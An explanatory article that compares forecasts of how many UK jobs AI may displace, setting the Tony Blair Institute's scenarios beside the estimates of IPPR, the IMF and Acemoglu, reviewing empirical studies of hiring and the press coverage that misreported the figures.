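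Researchers try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to it. The consultancy McKinsey found that between 2022 and 2025, British job adverts fell by 38 per cent in highly exposed occupations and 21 per cent in the least exposed. Since adverts also fell where AI could do little, more than half of the decline in highly exposed occupations would probably have happened without it.

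A King's College London working paper of December 2025, by Klein Teeselink, tracked British job postings before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the UK government's account of the paper, postings fell by 3.9 per cent for each standard deviation of extra AI exposure, which is a typical gap between one occupation and another. The difference became statistically significant about seven months after the release and then widened. It was concentrated in high-salary occupations, with no significant change in low-salary ones.

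That pattern fits AI well, because chatbots are most useful in well-paid office work. But postings returned to their original level after about 20 months, even though AI kept improving and spreading. Firms may have held back on hiring while they worked out what the tools could do, or something temporary and unrelated to AI may have caused the drop.

Interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, who studied the American labour market over 33 months, pointed out that rates began to rise in early 2022, before the public had generative AI. Higher rates hit information, finance and professional services especially hard, which are also among the industries most exposed to AI. The researchers found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions.

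A Danish study avoids part of this problem because it measured whether people and workplaces had adopted AI. It found no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, even among early adopters and heavy daily users, and no change in how many jobs the workplaces created or cut. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations. But the results may not apply to Britain, and the study was published in 2025, so it covers only the first years of the technology.

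Young workers may be the exception. In American payroll data, employment of early-career workers fell by 13 per cent in occupations highly exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones. In Britain, the number of 16-to-24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024. The UK government warned against attributing that fall directly to AI, and the survey's small samples probably explain part of such a large one-year drop in a narrow group. Together, the studies suggest that AI has reduced some hiring of junior office staff, but too little so far to show in national employment.

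### Jobs that disappear without redundancies

Redundancy figures are also a poor test of TBI's forecast, because they don't include the people whom firms never hire. If ten of the 100 clerks in the insurance office retire or resign and the managers don't replace them, TBI's method would still count ten displaced workers, because it converts hours saved into jobs. But the official count of redundancies would be zero.

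Much of the harm would fall on people looking for a first job. TBI found the lowest time savings among 16-to-19-year-olds, but it measured jobs that people already had. Vigar notes that about a million young people in Britain were not in education, employment or training in November 2026, a level last exceeded in 2013. AI is at most a small part of the reason, but it would add to the problem.

TBI's method also leaves out jobs lost when a firm loses business because of other companies' AI, since it counts only jobs that firms cut after saving time with their own AI. In September 2026 the newspaper group Reach announced 220 editorial job cuts as fewer readers arrived from search engines, partly because AI-generated answers give people less reason to click through to a newspaper's site.

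### Preparing for something worse

Most of the Tony Blair Institute's 13 recommendations suit a gradual change that gives workers time to prepare. The institute wanted the government to build an Early Awareness and Opportunity System, which would warn workers at least a year ahead if their jobs were at risk and suggest training or other careers. It also proposed an AI job-matching service, free online courses, and additional student loans for people who retrain in areas with skills shortages.

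TBI proposed an individual savings account, called a LIFESPAN fund, to provide income between jobs. Workers would put in at least 1 per cent of their salary unless they opted out, and employers would match it. After two years' work, someone who lost a job could draw up to two-thirds of their previous income for up to two years. But at the minimum rate, the account would hold only about two weeks' pay after two years and, before any investment returns, less than four months' pay after 15 years. It would therefore help most if the disruption came as late as TBI expected.

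The last recommendation covers futures that the four scenarios exclude. TBI asked ministers to plan for AI that could perform an ever-higher share of tasks, and to decide in advance on trigger points for switching policies. One possibility was a shorter working week, which would raise questions such as how to adjust the pay of part-time and self-employed workers.

The government has started mostly with research and training. It set up an AI and Future of Work Unit, which intends to publish regular indicators of AI's abilities, adoption and effects on jobs. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), by September 2026 there was also an AI Economics Institute, and the government aimed to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. The government's Rapid Response Service for redundant workers, which TBI had criticised for reacting too late, still begins only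 when someone is under threat of redundancy or working out their notice.

Koopman (2026) later reported, in *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*, that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made preparing for a severe disruption of the jobs market a top priority. The UK's contingency plan could include changes to labour policy and regulation. Narayan said there was no evidence that AI had reduced overall UK employment, but he thought official figures might be missing part of its effect, because one technology company had told him it was recruiting fewer people after automating some tasks. If the plan has trigger points of the sort TBI wanted, they should therefore include a fall in hiring for exposed jobs, since a rise in redundancies may come too late.

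## Press coverage, and the estimates of the IMF, IPPR and economists

When the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) published its estimates in November 2024, the Guardian and Euronews both reported 3 million displaced jobs alongside "relatively modest" losses. TBI had used those words only for redundancies in the peak year, compared with the usual 450,000. Desmarais's Euronews article, *AI could displace three million UK jobs*, applied them to "long-term losses" in its headline and left out the 450,000 figure.

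Most of the other figures in the Euronews article were accurate. It gave the range of 1 to 3 million, the yearly peaks, and the best guess that unemployment would rise by the low hundreds of thousands. But it didn't mention the four scenarios, so a reader would conclude that AI could displace 3 million people and add only a few hundred thousand to unemployment. None of TBI's scenarios has that result. The 3 million comes from the whirlwind scenario, in which unemployment peaks 1.5 million higher, and the best guess comes from the tailwind scenario, in which half as many people lose their jobs. Desmarais also reported that AI could add up to 180,000 to unemployment by 2030, but left out TBI's best guess of 30,000.

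The Tony Blair Institute bears much of the blame, because its executive summary gives the figures of 3 million and the low hundreds of thousands in neighbouring paragraphs. The 1.5 million figure appears only in the chapter on the scenarios, which journalists may not have read.

In *AI May Displace 3M Jobs, But Only Modest Job Losses Expected*, on the technology news site Digit, Greenberg wrote that actual job losses would be "only in the hundreds", which is too low by a factor of about a thousand. Later in the article, Greenberg wrote that unemployment could be up by 180,000 by 2030. Greenberg also wrote that between 60,000 and 275,000 jobs would go "every year over two decades". Those figures are for the peak year, and 275,000 a year for 20 years would come to 5.5 million jobs, nearly twice TBI's highest total. *Blair report on AI's impact on labour markets*, a summary by the Australian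 law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gave the number of tasks in the O\*NET database as 200,000 instead of nearly 20,000.

A year later, PoliticsHome covered the estimates better. In *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, Vickers gave the number of jobs displaced, the peak year and the re-employment lag for both the most likely scenario and the worst one. Vickers also explained that the lag was one of the main uncertainties, which the November 2024 reports had not done, but gave no unemployment figure for either scenario.

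The press had treated IPPR's estimates very differently in March 2024. *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* (Anghel, 2024), a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran, put IPPR's worst case in the headline. IPPR's press release for the study, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), had done the same, although it added that a "job apocalypse" was not inevitable. Journalists covering the TBI and IPPR estimates mostly followed each think tank's own summary. IPPR led with its worst case and wanted the government to intervene. TBI, which wanted faster adoption, left its worst case out.

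### Why the figures cannot be ranked

A week after TBI's report came out, Big Issue's *Millions of lost jobs or a four-day working week?* set TBI's estimate of 1 to 3 million displaced jobs beside IPPR's 7.9 million. The two figures come from different stages of the calculation, which makes IPPR look far gloomier. IPPR's figure is the number of jobs that would be lost if every employer turned all the time saved into job cuts. TBI's equivalent is the 6 million workers it would take to supply the hours saved. Its 3 million assumes that firms turn only half of that time into job cuts.

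Two other estimates often appear in the same discussions. In January 2024, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted the workers whose occupations are highly exposed to AI in *Gen-AI*. Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In July 2026, Bellon, Deb and colleagues at the IMF published an estimate for British output in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*.

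| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | UK private-sector workers made redundant | Several decades | 0.8 to 3 million, most likely 1.5 million |
| *Transformed by AI*, AI as of 2024 | Share of UK working hours exposed, and jobs lost | None given | 11% of hours; 0 to 1.5 million jobs, central scenario 545,000 |
| *Transformed by AI*, AI built into firms' systems | The same | None given | 59% of hours; 0 to 7.9 million jobs, central scenario 4.4 million |
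| Cazzaniga and colleagues | Share of workers in highly exposed occupations | None: a snapshot | 40% worldwide, 60% in advanced economies, almost 70% in the UK |
| Acemoglu | Rise in US productivity | 10 years | About 0.7% |
| Bellon and colleagues | Rise in UK output | 10 years | About 8% |

Only the first three rows contain a number of jobs, and only TBI gave a timetable for its number. IPPR assumed that organisations would use AI wherever they could, but did not say when they would do so.

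The exposure figures also rest on different definitions. IPPR asked GPT-4 whether AI could help a person do each of 22,000 tasks at least 50 per cent faster, which means in a third less time. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* required a reduction of only a quarter, so it would count some tasks that IPPR would not. IPPR's *Revealed* (2025) gave a figure of up to 70 per cent, but that covers only tasks in the "knowledge economy" and does not mean that exposure had risen from 59 per cent.

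Unlike TBI, IPPR published how often GPT-4 agreed with its researchers on a sample of tasks, which was 87 per cent for the AI of the time and 76 per cent for integrated AI. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 11 per cent of the sampled tasks were exposed, answering "no" every time would have been right for 89 per cent of them.

The IMF's figure of 60 per cent is the share of workers in rich countries whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues ranked occupations by how far the abilities they need overlap with what AI can do, and counted those above the median as highly exposed. About half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition, and the figure would stay the same if AI became twice as capable in every occupation. The IMF's percentages are useful for comparing countries, but they cannot show how many jobs AI threatens.

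The IMF economists then divided the exposed jobs by how likely AI is to help the worker rather than replace them. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed, for example, but society is unlikely to let AI issue rulings unsupervised, while few people would object to it doing a clerk's filing. In the average advanced economy, 27 per cent of workers are in exposed jobs that AI would probably support, and 33 per cent are in exposed jobs where it is more likely to replace people. In the UK the two groups are about equal, so each is roughly 35 per cent of the workforce. The economists were measuring exposure, not forecasting redundancies, even for the second group.

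### IPPR's estimate in TBI's terms

IPPR's figures can be converted, because they start from working hours as TBI's do. The first step is to turn exposed hours into saved hours. If AI makes every exposed task exactly 50 per cent faster, it saves a third of the time spent on 59 per cent of working hours, or about 20 per cent of all hours. TBI's shedding share of one quarter then gives:

25 million private-sector workers × 20 per cent × one quarter = about 1.2 million jobs

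If "50 per cent faster" instead means half the time, the answer is 1.8 million. IPPR's total lies between the two figures. About 6 million of its 7.9 million jobs would be in the private sector if jobs there are as exposed as elsewhere. A quarter of those is 1.5 million, the same as TBI's most likely figure.

The conversion needs several assumptions:

- Every exposed task speeds up by the threshold amount and no more.
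- All firms adopt integrated AI.
- Firms in every industry shed the same quarter of the time saved.

It also does not account for a difference in scope. IPPR covered only generative AI, while TBI also included sensors and robots, but this matters little because most of TBI's time savings come from software.

The two think tanks nearly agree on how much time AI could save. IPPR's 7.9 million jobs are about 24 per cent of the 33 million people in the labour force, and TBI put the saving across the whole economy at 22.9 per cent. Their headline numbers differ because they expect employers to use the saved time differently. In IPPR's central scenario, firms turn 56 per cent of the saved time into job cuts, more than twice TBI's share.

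The Tony Blair Institute and IPPR reports both point to about 1.5 million jobs, but this agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the estimates are not independent. Both organisations had GPT-4 rate O\*NET tasks and combined the ratings with the same British household survey, so an error in GPT-4's ratings would probably affect both results in the same direction. The Tony Blair Institute also cites IPPR's study as support for its shedding share of one quarter.

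The IMF's figures cannot be converted in the same way, because the shedding share applies to hours that AI has saved, and the IMF did not estimate those hours. The 35 per cent of British workers in the more threatened group would be about 11.5 million people. Taking a quarter of them gives 2.9 million, very close to TBI's upper figure, but assumes that AI can do the whole of every job in the group.

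In IPPR's three scenarios, GDP growth depends on whether employers use AI to produce more or to cut staff. With integrated AI, if firms keep all their staff and produce more, nobody loses a job and GDP rises by 13 per cent. In the central scenario, 4.4 million jobs are lost and GDP rises by 6.3 per cent. In the worst case, 7.9 million jobs are lost and GDP does not rise, because firms produce the same amount with fewer people. *Transformed by AI* calls the worst case "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes", but IPPR's press release called it "a real possibility" if the government did nothing.

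The study was right to call the loss of 7.9 million jobs extreme. For that many jobs to go, firms would have to save a quarter of their labour without cutting prices, raising wages or spending the profits in any way that created work. Government policy could affect how many jobs are lost, but even without it, some of the money saved would be spent in ways that create work.

### How much AI would raise output

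Acemoglu's estimate is the most cautious in the table, and its formula shows why. It multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms would find it profitable to automate within ten years × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

With Acemoglu's values, that is 19.9 per cent × 23 per cent × 27 per cent × 57 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent over the decade. The 23 per cent matters most. It is the share of exposed tasks that Acemoglu expected to be worth automating by the mid-2030s, and it means AI would affect under 5 per cent of the economy's tasks. If British firms saved labour at that rate and shed a quarter of the labour saved, AI would displace fewer than 80,000 private-sector workers in ten years.

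The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) matched its breeze scenario to Acemoglu's estimate. GDP in this scenario is only 0.6 per cent higher by 2035, which TBI described as closely aligned with Acemoglu's more pessimistic predictions. Acemoglu made no estimate beyond the first decade, after which adoption in the breeze scenario speeds up and GDP ends 5 per cent higher by 2050. TBI similarly compared growth in its jet stream scenario with projections by Goldman Sachs and the IMF. Its scenarios therefore span the range of published views on growth, which is a sensible way to choose them, but means they can't be used to test those views.

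The 27 per cent saving in labour costs came from experiments with AI from 2022 and 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation using experiments with newer models and a projection of further progress. It replaces the 27 per cent with 175 per cent and drops the restriction to tasks that are profitable to automate. The result is a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate.

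That result is probably too high. A worker who becomes 175 per cent more productive does the same task in 36 per cent of the time, which saves 64 per cent of the labour cost, and no improvement can save more than 100 per cent. With 64 per cent in the formula, the gain is about 7 per cent. If firms still found only 23 per cent of the exposed tasks worth automating, the gain would be less than 2 per cent. Better models alone therefore do not raise Acemoglu's estimate much. It matters more whether they also make many more tasks worth automating, and falling prices suggest that they do. Bellon and colleagues cite data showing that the cost of using AI models has fallen by about 90 per cent a year.

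The IMF economists kept Acemoglu's 27 per cent but assumed that adoption would spread twice as fast as earlier automation, reaching its long-run level in 17 years. In their model, UK output is about 3 per cent higher after five years and 8 per cent higher after ten. The ten-year figure is well above the 2 per cent that TBI expected by 2035 in the tailwind scenario, and also above the 6 per cent at the top of its range. The economists presented their result as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the government has already dealt with slow planning decisions, high energy costs and a shortage of finance for growing firms.

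The make-up of the gain matters more for jobs than its size. Only 1.4 of the 8 percentage points come from using labour and capital more efficiently. The rest comes from firms investing in more equipment and software, some of which does work that people did before. TBI estimated the opposite balance, with 8 points from productivity and 3 from investment. If the IMF's balance is right, AI looks more like the "so-so automation" that TBI thought it would avoid, and the extra demand for labour that brings displaced workers back into work would be weaker. Bellon and colleagues did not model displacement, but they noted that in other work with the same model, wages rise overall but many workers earn less.

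### The estimates in 2026

The Irish Times' *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026) reported from the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026 that the fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had called AI's effect on jobs "a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless". According to Koopman (2026), in *'Slow-moving tsunami'*, Georgieva again said that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in wealthier countries. These figures date from January 2024. The method behind them would produce much the same result however good AI became, so the lack of change over nearly three years of rapid progress does not show that the threat was stable.

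Georgieva's new evidence was an IMF study of the American labour market. It found that AI's net effect on employment was positive, but the growth was in lower-paid work, such as services and the construction of data centres. Routine office jobs were shrinking, and young people who would once have started their careers in them were "now serving coffee in Starbucks", as quoted in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

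TBI's estimate of the effect on unemployment does not include moves into lower-paid work. The IMF's earlier data on British workers suggest that education would strongly affect who has to make such moves. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that more than a third of graduates who left jobs that AI is likely to replace moved into work that AI is likely to support, and that people without degrees were less likely to do so. Many of these workers changed jobs by choice in ordinary years, so people forced out by AI may do worse.

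IPPR also kept its old estimate. In a May 2026 press release, IPPR (2026) said it "estimates that up to eight million UK jobs could eventually be displaced", which is the extreme case from its earlier study. IPPR's Carsten Jung told Vickers that AI agents make it easier to build AI into systems that were not designed for it, so the second phase may come sooner than he had thought. This is a better argument for taking large estimates more seriously than in 2024, but it affects the timing and does not make it more likely that firms would turn all the time they save into job cuts.

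The same release reported a survey in which one worker in 25 said they had lost a job because of AI. Across the labour force that would be 1.3 million people, nearly as many as are made redundant in Britain in three years. Some respondents may have counted lost freelance work, or blamed AI for a decision their employer made for other reasons. The figure is better evidence of how workers see AI than of how many of them it has displaced.

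In *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (March 2026), the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued, by contrast, that mass unemployment was improbable. It would require AI both to produce huge productivity gains and to mainly replace workers instead of making them more productive. The firm said there was plenty of evidence so far of AI helping people do their jobs better, but accepted that AI might prove better at automating jobs than earlier technologies.

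The current evidence is less reassuring than Oxford Economics suggests, because a tool that helps a worker do more can also let an employer hire fewer people. IPPR and TBI both based their estimates of job losses on that kind of help. Oxford Economics also argues that if AI pushed up unemployment and held down inflation, central banks would probably cut interest rates and governments would spend more, which would create jobs elsewhere. This effect, which TBI's two routes back to work leave out, is a good reason to doubt that unemployment would stay 1.5 million higher for long. But lower interest rates would help builders and cafés more than payroll departments, so they would do less about the loss of pay and careers that Georgieva described.
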